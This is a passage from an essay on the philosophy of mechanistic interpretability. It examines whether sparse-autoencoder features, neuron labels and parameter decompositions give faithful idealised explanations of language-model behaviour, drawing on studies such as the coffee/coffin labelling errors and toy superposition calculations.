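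LIME and a similar method, SHAP, do poorly on these tests. In one comparison, the best method of this kind agreed with the network about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan thinks even 80% may be too low to support causal claims. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule directly, but Slack and colleagues had made LIME and SHAP hide the input that mattered most, which suggests that these methods don't reliably follow the rule.

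Counterfactual methods explain a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, by finding a small change that would have reversed it, such as having less debt. Their defenders say that these explanations cannot be false, because they come from the network's own behaviour. Sullivan replies that many changes would reverse a decision, and that presenting a few of them implies that they are the important ones. Whether a factor can be left out also depends on the explanation's purpose. If an applicant's gender made the biggest difference, advice on how to get a loan could reasonably omit it, because the applicant cannot act on it. The same advice would be deceptive if the lender presented it as the reason for the decision. Good advice also has to account for how the inputs affect one another in the world, which most of these methods do not attempt. Sullivan therefore concludes that failure is widespread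 among both types of method, assuming that they are meant to be minimalist idealisations.

### What the same tests ask of features

Sullivan does not discuss SAEs, but we can apply the same tests to them. The Dallas account is meant to explain an answer, so it needs to pass a causal test. A warning signal would only have to meet a lower standard.

Under the rule about matching outputs, the transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues substituted for a model's MLPs clearly fails without error nodes and passes with them. But any dictionary would pass with error nodes, even one made of random directions, because the nodes supply whatever the features leave out.

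The elimination rule is more informative. Applied to features, it means that we can remove any selection of the omitted features without changing the answer. Removing them all at once is not a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose that "Austin" is 2 points ahead of its nearest rival, and that the explanation omits one feature that adds 3 points to this lead and another that subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the lead at 2, but removing only the first puts "Austin" 1 point behind and changes the model's answer, so the explanation has left out something that made a difference. With 30 omitted features there are more than a billion selections, so researchers have to sample them or search for the ones most likely to change the answer.

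More than one explanation can also pass the rule. If either of two features alone is enough to produce "Austin", an account that cites only the first passes, because removing the second changes nothing, and so does an account that cites only the second. Elimination can show that an explanation omits too much, but it can't always identify a single correct one.

Whether an idealised explanation works may also depend on who reads it. The ideal gas law works well partly because physicists know where it is false. A manager who reads that a "deception" feature was inactive might conclude that the model was honest, because the label doesn't show how often the feature misses deception. Under Sullivan's framework, this would be a failure even if the feature were a good idealisation for the researchers who found it.

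### Must explanations of black boxes be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. Rudin holds that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" and would rather people built models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the reasoning. An explanation that fully captured how a black box made its decisions would make the same predictions, so nobody would need the black box, and nobody can trust an explanation that often makes different predictions.

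This argument treats an explanation as a rival model that could take over the network's job, but a feature-level explanation of one answer could not do that job. The Dallas diagram could be entirely correct about a few prompts and still not be able to replace Haiku, which also writes poems and code. An explanation can also be inaccurate in some cases but trustworthy within a known range, as the ideal gas law is. Rudin's examples of replaceable black boxes come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. The case for replacement is strongest where an interpretable model can do the same job, and it is much harder to see what would replace a general-purpose language model.

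*The Secrets of Machine Learning* raises an objection that is harder to dismiss, which is that an explanation can rely on different variables from the black box because variables are often correlated. Suppose a bank's network uses income and an explanation of it uses postcode. If postcode predicts income well, the explanation will usually match the network's decisions but will misidentify their cause. A feature could mislead in the same way if it tends to be active when the real cause is. Only an intervention that changes one without the other could reveal the mistake.

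Scientists sometimes train a network to predict a phenomenon, explain the network, and then draw conclusions about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that these conclusions don't follow, even if the network predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly. For example, suppose that a process adds the numbers from 1 to n one by one, and that a network predicts the total by calculating n(n + 1)/2. The prediction is always correct, but a perfect explanation of the network would describe a multiplication and a division that never happen in the process.

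Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations support at most a weak form of understanding, in which we learn how the phenomenon might work. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares neural networks to Schelling's model of segregation, which is often thought to have the same limitation. In this model, people on a checkerboard who merely want some of their neighbours to be like them end up in separate areas. This shows how segregation could arise, but not why any actual city is segregated. Oh and Jin add that even a suggestion about how something might work needs support from theory or experiment before scientists should take it seriously.

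None of this counts against the Dallas account, which is about Haiku, not the geography of Texas. Oh and Jin accept that an account of a network's internal circuits can be informative about the network, but this does not settle whether the account is correct.

### No theory of when features are independent

A stronger objection from sceptics to the comparison with gases is that nobody can calculate from an SAE's dictionary on which prompts its features will act independently. The earlier estimate of interference does not provide this, because it assumed random feature directions. For gases, by contrast, physicists can derive the virial equation from statistical mechanics, and the size of its terms shows when they can treat molecules as if they did not interact. In the nitrogen example, two constants were enough to calculate the range in which the ideal gas law works.

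The answer may also vary from case to case. Sullivan points out that assuming variables are independent is an idealisation only if they depend on each other; otherwise the assumption is true. Two features might act independently when a model writes code but not when it writes poetry, and a single verdict on a whole dictionary would leave out this difference.

Defenders can reply that interpretability researchers need theory less than physicists do, because they can measure and alter a network exactly. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by elsiejang1, reports that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as a "strange science", which starts with fully specified mathematical objects and still has to study them by experiment. A researcher can record every activation in a network, change one and rerun the network with everything else the same, which no physicist can do with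 the molecules in a container. To test whether two features act independently on a prompt, the researcher removes each one separately and then both together. If removing the first lowers the lead of "Austin" by 2 points and removing the second lowers it by 1, independence predicts that removing both will lower it by 3.

This reply works for the prompts and interventions that researchers have tried. If they test 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but only for prompts from the same source. They can't test every combination of features, because the roughly 12 million features in use in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form about 72 trillion pairs. A physicist with a theory can predict, without an experiment, that the ideal gas law will fail for nitrogen at 0.06 litres.

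Measurement can therefore replace theory in explaining a particular answer, but it is a poor substitute for theory in predicting whether the same explanation will hold in untested situations, which is often what matters for safety.

### Against one true decomposition

Sullivan suggests using several methods together if one fails, as chemists do with two incompatible models of molecular bonds. Slack and colleagues' attacks on LIME did not work on SHAP, so someone who used both would have been harder to fool, although attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. But it is hard to decide what to believe when the methods disagree. Sullivan has no rule for combining them and expects developing one to take a lot of work.

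Williams and colleagues are more relaxed about disagreement because they doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Interpretability researchers sometimes describe their aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", which implies that the divisions already exist. Researchers tend to see a defect when SAEs of different sizes produce coarser or finer features, but Williams and colleagues reply that this is a defect only if one set of features is the true one.

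They support this with examples from biology. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no level is the uniquely mechanistic one. A scientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one account of the brain, and in another explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Which account is more useful depends on what the scientist wants to know. Williams and colleagues say the same of networks, since researchers might want to control outputs, understand how a model generalises or detect deception. Their view, explanatory pluralism, is that science often needs several overlapping models made for different purposes.

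This also answers a common complaint about mechanistic interpretability. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that complex systems do not easily reduce to simple mechanisms, and that scientists study them through higher-level patterns instead. Pluralists can agree that higher-level patterns matter and still look for mechanisms at that level, since features are already higher-level than individual weights.

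The biological examples show that coarse and fine descriptions can both be correct. Similarly, one dictionary for a network could have a "dog" feature and another a feature for each breed, without any conflict. But the examples do not show that every pair of dictionaries is compatible. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, one dictionary has separate features for colours and shapes, and the other has features only for their combinations. The two suggest different answers about whether the network can change the colour and keep the shape, and an experiment could favour one over the other, whatever the researcher's purpose.

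Williams and colleagues propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts. One worry is that this makes "explains" mean the same as "is useful". Two cases in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) show that prediction and intervention can both succeed without explanation.

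In one thought experiment, we divide a network's weights into made-up parts, one for each training example. Each part gives exactly the network's output on its own example, and we ignore it on all the others. This decomposition would predict all the network's outputs on the training data, but it would amount to a giant lookup table that someone could construct without looking inside the network.

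The other is a real experiment on control. Bushnaq and colleagues worked out the role of a piece of a small language model's weights, then edited it by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". For comparison, they trained a LoRA, a conventional add-on to the weights, to do the same thing. With 947 training examples, the LoRA balanced the intended effect and side effects better than the hand edit, although training a LoRA requires no understanding of how the model produces emoticons. They stress that the comparison was preliminary and that they used the first editing technique they tried.

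Pluralists need causal understanding to distinguish explanations from useful tools. Williams and colleagues partly specify what this understanding involves by separating mechanistic models, which aim to capture causal structure, from merely descriptive ones. If a decomposition must first be right about how the parts of the network affect one another, researchers can choose among the correct decompositions to suit their purposes. This moderate pluralism fits well with Potochnik's view that one event embodies many causal patterns. A more permissive version, in which better control could make up for a false causal account, would no longer distinguish explanations from useful tools.

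### Mechanisms instead of features

Some researchers agree that features are the wrong units but still hope to find the right ones. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) complains that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature and suggests mechanisms as the basic unit instead.

On this proposal, researchers divide up the network's weights rather than its activations. They write the list of weights as a sum of lists called parameter components. There are infinitely many ways to do this, so Sharkey adds two requirements. The network should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't involve that fact. Components that meet these requirements are the network's mechanisms,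 and a feature is just a property of the input that activates one of them.

This makes what a network computes more basic than what it represents. If a network stores the days of the week in a circle, Sharkey would say that some mechanism needs them in that arrangement. The researcher Adam Shai replied that the argument works just as well for activations, since one could define mechanisms as circuits of features and say that these are basic. Sharkey answered that the proposal keeps most of the older ideas and is designed to fix their problems, but this leaves Shai's point largely unanswered. One clear difference is that parameter components have to add up to the original weights, whereas an SAE can keep adding narrower features. A reader on the essay's LessWrong page worried that researchers might still explain many small components and be left with a large one they couldn't explain.

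*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the method and tested it on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues, who include Sharkey, applied a later version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They divided its weight matrices into pieces of the form UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors. Each piece turns an activation h into (V·h)U, so it reads from one direction and writes to another. They trained a second network to estimate which pieces matter for each token, and trained the pieces so that removing any combination of the others would barely change the output. This requirement is close to Sullivan's elimination rule, applied to weights instead of inputs. It also excludes the lookup table, because the parts made for other examples would ruin the output if some of them stayed switched on.

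Some of the results were encouraging. Of the thousands of pieces in use, an average of 205 mattered for each token. Leaving out the unexplained remainder raised the model's average prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used most of any extra capacity.

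The pieces did less well on the strict version of the elimination test. Removing random combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces raised the loss to 2.84. Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for the most harmful combinations and measured how far removing them moved the output probabilities from the original ones, where 0 means no change. The result was 0.83 after 20 search steps and about 25 after 160, which showed that random tests had made the decomposition look much more robust than it was.

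Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that researchers might realistically make, on the inputs they care about. They don't require complete robustness because a thorough enough search can exploit noise in parts of the network that are barely involved in an answer, and an explanation that included all of those parts would be too long to be useful. They call an account that leaves them out "mostly" faithful. This is another idealisation, since it treats a small role as no role, and the acceptable range again depends on the researcher's purpose. They also lack a principled measure of how simple a component is, so a different measure might produce a different set of mechanisms.

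## Do features have single meanings?

The Dallas explanation depends on "Texas" being a good description of the features given that label. Training an SAE produces only a numbered list of directions, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for, if anything. When a label is wrong, the feature may have a single meaning that the label misses, or it may have several unrelated meanings that no simple label would fit. The assumption of single meanings is false only in the second case.

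### How a feature gets its label

A dictionary can have millions of features, so researchers leave most of the labelling to another language model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score.

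A feature's label can fit the passages it came from and still be wrong, because a handful of passages usually have several things in common. Passages about coffee share a topic, a kind of drink and the letters "coff". If the feature responds to only one of these, the passages do not show which.

The scoring can also be too lenient. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 500 tokens has about a 95% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, the label "Socrates" would get a perfect score for predicting that the feature stays off, even though the label leaves out Los Angeles.

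A feature's label can be wrong in two ways. The feature has low specificity if it often fires where the label does not apply, and low sensitivity if it often fails to fire where the label does apply. When a property is rare, even a feature with high specificity may fire mostly on passages that lack the property. Suppose a property occurs in one passage in 1,000, and its feature fires on 90% of those passages and 1% of the others. About 92% of the passages on which the feature fires will then lack the property.

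### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested feature labels in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Some features behaved as their labels implied. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when the researchers strengthened this feature, it completed it with coffee.

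A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" actually responded to the token "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". The researchers then gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the feature, it used words such as "casket" instead. The feature's effects, like its activations, therefore matched the letters "coff". Similarly, a "Morocco" feature fired on "morsel" and "morals", and a feature supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on the exposure of a photograph.

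Ronge and colleagues think such cases undermine the aim of finding features that match human concepts. But the cases don't show that the features have several meanings. "Contains the letters 'coff'" is a single, definite property, and detecting it would be useful in a network that processes text in pieces.

Other cases are harder to fix with a better label. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens, which no topic could explain.

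Labels were also poor at distinguishing similar features. Layer 18 had five coffee features, and Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. Only two of the five lists drew the strongest response from the intended feature. They picked their examples by hand and did not try to make them representative, so the study shows that serious labelling errors are easy to find, but not how common they are.

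### Features that stay silent

Reading the passages on which a feature fires can't reveal where it should have fired but didn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for these failures with generated text. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short texts that activated it and asked a language model to write ten more of the same kind. They did not show the model a label for the feature, so a bad label could not affect the result. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

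They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, another small open model. They dropped features that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing when their own examples were shortened, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. But 82 (about 6%) of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

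The failures came mostly from the features rather than from poorly generated texts. People compared some of the generated texts with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. The true rate could be higher than 6%, because the filtering probably favoured simple features. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries may not remove the errors.

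A feature sometimes fails to fire on text that fits its label. One known cause is what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, in which the sparsity penalty can make a specialised feature fire in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose a network represents mathematics along one direction and algebra along another, perpendicular to it. A text about geometry uses only the first direction, and a text about algebra uses both. As in the earlier example of merged properties, a single "algebra" feature that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the algebra text's activation with a smaller penalty than two separate features would incur. Training therefore favours a dictionary whose "mathematics" feature fires on geometry but not on algebra.

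Every example of this "mathematics" feature would be about mathematics, so its label would look correct. But a researcher who removed the feature while the model solved an equation would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using its general representation of mathematics. The model would still be using that representation through the "algebra" feature, which now includes the mathematics direction.

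### The most active features

Averages over a whole dictionary can hide problems in the features that explanations use most. Zhang and Wang argue that a good dictionary should match features to concepts one to one, cover all the concepts, have no unused features and activate only a few features at a time. They call features that meet these conditions atomic interpretable units. They examined more than 600 SAEs, especially their "dominant" features, which supply the largest share of total feature activity on an average input.

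Their test avoids the Socrates problem. A language model gets a feature's label and three texts, on which the feature has low, medium and high activity, and ranks the texts by activity. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The dominant features did worse in about 65% of the SAEs. The gap was around five or six points for some types of SAE, but two types showed no significant difference.

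Zhang and Wang conclude that the features that contribute most to a model's computation are the least monosemantic, but their evidence seems weaker than that claim. The gap of 2.3 points is small, and a feature can account for a large share of the activity without having a large effect on the output. In Templeton and colleagues' experiment, for example, the features that mattered most to the output "Sacramento" were often far from the most active. A feature may also score low because it is hard to describe briefly, not because it has several meanings. Zhang and Wang did find a similar pattern in artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and did not need a language model as judge.

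Zhang and Wang's results on redundancy are more worrying for labels. They counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per feature as the average. In some of these pairs, the features fire in different contexts but add nearly the same thing to the activation, which Zhang and Wang call sharding.

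In one dictionary, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When the researchers added each feature's direction separately at places where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 points. Labelling these features by what triggers them would give them different names and hide how similar their effects are.

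### Reading what a unit writes

Researchers can also use the weights to work out what a feature does, without any sample of text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair of directions, one that determines when it fires and one that it adds to the activation. They compared the first with the vectors the model uses for input tokens, and the second with those it uses to score possible output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched input tokens, and features in late layers mostly matched output tokens.

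In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "frozen", "cold" and "ice". The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples, but their labels did predict the effects of removing features. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, removing a feature that promoted a coherent group changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature that did not. A feature that promotes no coherent group may still have a definite function, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, but no list of words would describe that function.

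The case for single neurons also relies on looking at outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call an MLP neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it always adds the same vector, varying only in size and sign, whatever triggers it. In Part 1, they interpreted these vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The automated label for their "John" neuron, which is based on the neuron's triggers, does not mention "John". Their figure of about 1% for neurons with unrelated concepts covers only what neurons add, so it does not imply that the other 99% respond to only one property.

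Cammarata's figure of roughly 90% counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately. In many recent models a neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add either its arrow or the opposite one. Cammarata calls each sign a pole, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two clean poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

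The standard for "one job" is fairly generous. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another detected the letters "iy" early in training, later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a neuron growing outwards from its original meaning, rather than the arbitrary mixing that superposition predicts. This is plausible, but a label such as "iy" would still not cover the phrase. Cammarata also says that the percentage depends on how much weight weak activations are given and on what counts as a single thing.

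Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence from a newer Qwen model. They grouped each neuron's firings by which other parts of the network drove it and which used its output. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their descriptions distinguished text that made a neuron fire from random text 95% of the time. This is a weak test of specificity. Random text rarely mentions coffins, so the label "coffee" would probably pass the test for the "coff" feature. A harder test was to replace a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most the method could repair.

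An explanation may need many neurons even when each one is clean. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to limit the increase in prediction loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Some of the apparent cleanness may also come from the router, which in many large models sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs. A neuron may then look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens it receives. inneratom-ai found evidence of this in two models, but had not yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues studied or tested the 90% figure.

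The findings about neurons and the case for learned features may be compatible. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that features overlap in the activations passed between layers, where there is more need for compression, but not among the MLP neurons, where interference would be too damaging. If so, researchers could often read MLP neurons directly but would still need something like an SAE for the activations passed between layers.

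### Can a feature mean anything on its own?

Holists about meaning hold that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Language models appear to fit this view, since they place words in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. SAEs seem to suggest an alternative, in which "king" is a sum of parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", each with its own meaning.

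An SAE rebuilds activations by adding features, but Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that this does not prove the alternative. By analogy, if we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be identical. We could then rebuild many words from a shared stock of strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

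Real features also don't look like units of meaning. In the small dictionary that Bricken and colleagues made, four features fire noticeably on "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth". One responds to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to a mixture of first-person words and words about time passing, and the fourth to verbs involving parts of the body. The first supplies nearly all of the word's meaning, and the others mostly reflect its grammar and surroundings.

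Grindrod also considers an older objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning on its own. But anything that picks out red things already picks out coloured things, so the "coloured" part seems redundant. Features make the problem worse because they come in degrees, so it is unclear what it would mean for "king" to have half as much of "royal".

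These are serious problems for the theory that features are the atoms of meaning, but a causal explanation doesn't require that theory to be true. A banknote has value only because of a system of banks, shops and habits, but handing one over still explains why someone left a shop with a newspaper. Similarly, a feature might stand for Texas only because of how it relates to other features, and still be a cause of the output "Austin" on a particular prompt.

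However, holism affects how we should label features. After absorption, the "mathematics" feature stands for mathematics other than algebra, but only because the dictionary also contains an "algebra" feature, so nobody could discover this by studying the "mathematics" feature alone.

### When a wrong label matters

An explanation that cites a labelled feature makes two causal claims: that the feature affected the output, and that it was active because the input had the property in the label. Removing the feature tests only the first claim. In the funeral experiment, the feature influenced the choice of "coffin" no matter what we call the feature. Someone who labels it "coffee" has found a real cause but misnamed it, and can correct the mistake by changing the name.

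The second claim can be false even on a prompt that the label seems to fit. Suppose a model reads about a coffee bar and the "coff" feature helps to produce the word "espresso". If the feature stands for coffee, it should stay active when we replace "coffee" with "latte", but if it responds only to the letters, it will switch off. In that case, the label "coffee" would lead us to predict the wrong result, so on Woodward's account it fails to explain what the model did.

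A label can also be wrong about many inputs without making an explanation wrong, as with the "Texas" feature that also fires on cowboy hats. The label only has to be right about the alternatives that the explanation is supposed to cover. Researchers can test this with inputs for which rival labels imply different activations. In the first step of the Dallas explanation, if the "Texas" features represent the state, they should activate on questions about Houston and El Paso that don't contain the word "Dallas". They should not activate when the prompt specifies the small city of Dallas in Oregon. If they did, the label "associated with the word 'Dallas'" would look more accurate.

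Missed cases matter less when explaining a single answer. If the "Texas" features were active and suppressing them changed the answer, it doesn't matter that they might not have activated for Lubbock. But missed cases undermine explanations that rely on a feature being inactive, such as the claim that a model solved an equation without using its general representation of mathematics. They also limit generalisations. As Tian and colleagues point out, if a feature for harmful requests activates on only some of them, studying it shows how the model handles those requests, not harmful requests in general.

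When a unit really does respond to unrelated properties, an accurate label makes the explanation longer. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for property A or property B. The label "A" wrongly implies that replacing A with B would switch the neuron off. "A or B" is accurate, but with ten properties the explanation would be too long to be of much use. Researchers can instead keep the label "A" and apply the explanation only to inputs without B. This is a legitimate idealisation if they know about B and have checked that it is absent, which they can't do by reading only the passages that activate the neuron most.

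## Do features act independently, and does the remainder matter?

An explanation can label every feature correctly and still be wrong about what the features do. The Dallas account assumes that the features' effects add up independently and that whatever the features leave out is unimportant. Neither assumption is strictly true, so we need to know how much error each one causes and on which inputs. We can calculate this exactly for a layer with only two dimensions.

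### Three features in two dimensions

Recall the layer that stores three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and let x be the list of their three values. If W is the matrix whose columns are the arrows, the activation is Wx, which contains only two numbers. A later layer reads the features back by calculating

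output = ReLU(WᵀWx),

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The matrix WᵀW has 1 everywhere on its diagonal and −½ everywhere else. A feature that is on therefore adds 1 to its own readout and takes ½ away from each of the others, which researchers call interference. If the features acted independently, the output would simply equal x.

| Features on | Readouts before ReLU | Output | Output if independent |
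|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The independent account is exact when at most one feature is on. With two on, each output is half what it should be. With all three on, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as when nothing is on, so every later layer computes the same result in both cases.

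If each feature is on with probability 0.05, independently of the others, at most one is on for 99.3% of inputs. If the probability is 0.5, the figure falls to 50%. When features are rare, the account has what a good idealisation needs: a definite pattern (each output follows its own feature) and a known range (inputs with at most one feature on). Within that range, the overlap is harmless because it only pushes the other readouts below zero, and ReLU sets them to zero. The account fails as features become more common, much as the ideal gas law fails when molecules are crowded.

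The 99.3% figure is inflated by the 86% of inputs for which no feature is on. People usually want to explain cases where some feature is on. When feature 1 is on, at least one other feature is also on 9.75% of the time, so an account of what feature 1 did would be wrong about one time in ten.

Whether the overlap matters also depends on what we want to explain. Suppose the network only checks whether each output is above ¼. When two features are on, their outputs of ½ each still pass this check, so the independent account is wrong only when all three features are on. If each feature is on with probability 0.05, this happens on one input in 8,000. The overlap then changes the size of the outputs, but almost never changes which features the network detects.

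If only feature 2 is on and a researcher switches on feature 1, the output for feature 2 falls from 1 to ½, although on the independent account it should not change. The two features rarely occur together without intervention, but switching on feature 1 in randomly chosen inputs creates a clash in 9.75% of them, compared with 0.7% of unedited inputs. The intervention itself moves the network out of the range in which the account is reliable.

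Stronger edits interfere more with other features. If the researcher raises the value of feature 1 from 1 to 2, the output for feature 2 disappears. Overlaps in large models are usually much smaller than ½, but a feature at ten times its normal strength with an overlap of −0.05 interferes as much as one at normal strength with an overlap of −½.

### How much overlap is unavoidable?

The overlap in this example is the smallest possible. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and evidence, give a lower limit for n arrows of length 1 in d dimensions. If we square the dot product of every ordered pair of different arrows and add up the results, the total is at least

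n(n − d)/d.

For three arrows in two dimensions this is 1.5. Spacing the arrows 120 degrees apart also gives 1.5, because each of the six ordered pairs has a squared dot product of ¼.

The limit is much less restrictive in large layers. With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap could be as low as 0.015. Two features can therefore be almost independent despite the crowding, but many small overlaps can add up. An earlier estimate put the combined interference from 40 active features in 4,096 dimensions at about 0.1, assuming that positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. If all 40 overlaps had the same sign, the total would be about 0.63, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. A linear readout guaranteed to work for every combination of active features has to allow for such cases, and according to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions it needs grows almost as the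 square of the number of active features.

The argument that features act independently is therefore statistical, so it can hold for most combinations of features and still fail for a particular prompt.

### Reducing interference in a language model

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether less overlap makes it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. They started with a theorem about a simplified model with a linear readout. It limits how far the output after an edit can depart from the output of a perfectly isolated edit. Part of this limit is proportional to

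δ² × (the sum of the edited feature's squared overlaps with all the others),

where δ is the size of the edit. In the three-feature layer, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so an edit of size 1 gives ½ and an edit of size 2 gives 2.

They then trained an existing SAE with 65,536 features further, adding a penalty on overlaps, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and retrained the model around it on maths problems. They found 12 features for men's first names and chose 30 word problems about men. In each problem they swapped the feature for one name with the feature for another, giving 3,960 tests in all. A perfectly isolated edit would change the name in the model's answer without changing the arithmetic.

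With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. This is good evidence that overlap had been interfering with the edit. But the model solved the problems about equally well at every level of the penalty, including none, so the ordinary amount of overlap did little harm to the arithmetic. Miller and colleagues point out that the name doesn't affect the answer to the problem. The test therefore can't show what happens when someone edits a feature that does affect the answer.

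Their other measurements were less clear. One scored how much of each answer's original wording survived the swap in order, with 1 meaning all of it. The average was 0.763 without a penalty, fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and was 0.773 with the strongest. The researchers had also retrained the model, so the study shows that a model can work well with nearly perpendicular features, but not that ordinary models have them.

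One of their edits shows that a feature's effect can depend on context, which is a separate issue from overlapping arrows. In the version of the model with the least overlap, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one that responded to passages about aquariums. The model rewrote the problem to be about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer. The feature that goes with fish tanks elsewhere produced a man's name where the sentence needed one.

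### Features that help one another

So far, overlap has been a nuisance that ReLU has to remove. This changes when features tend to occur together. Suppose features 1 and 2 always come on together, on 5% of inputs. Each is as rare as before, but with their arrows 120 degrees apart, the independent account would be wrong whenever they were on.

A network could store these features better by giving features 1 and 2 the same direction, with arrows of length 1/√2, and putting feature 3 at right angles to them with an arrow of length 1. Features 1 and 2 then each add ½ to their own readout and ½ to the other's, so when both are active, each readout is exactly 1. The output is correct on every input the network will meet, but the features are not independent, because switching off feature 1 reduces the output for feature 2 to ½.

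*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports the same effect in a small network trained on real text. The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each block. They trained the network to compress this record into fewer dimensions, up to about 1,000, and then rebuild it. The network used the formula from the three-feature example with an added constant, ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Because the features were words, the researchers knew which features each input contained.

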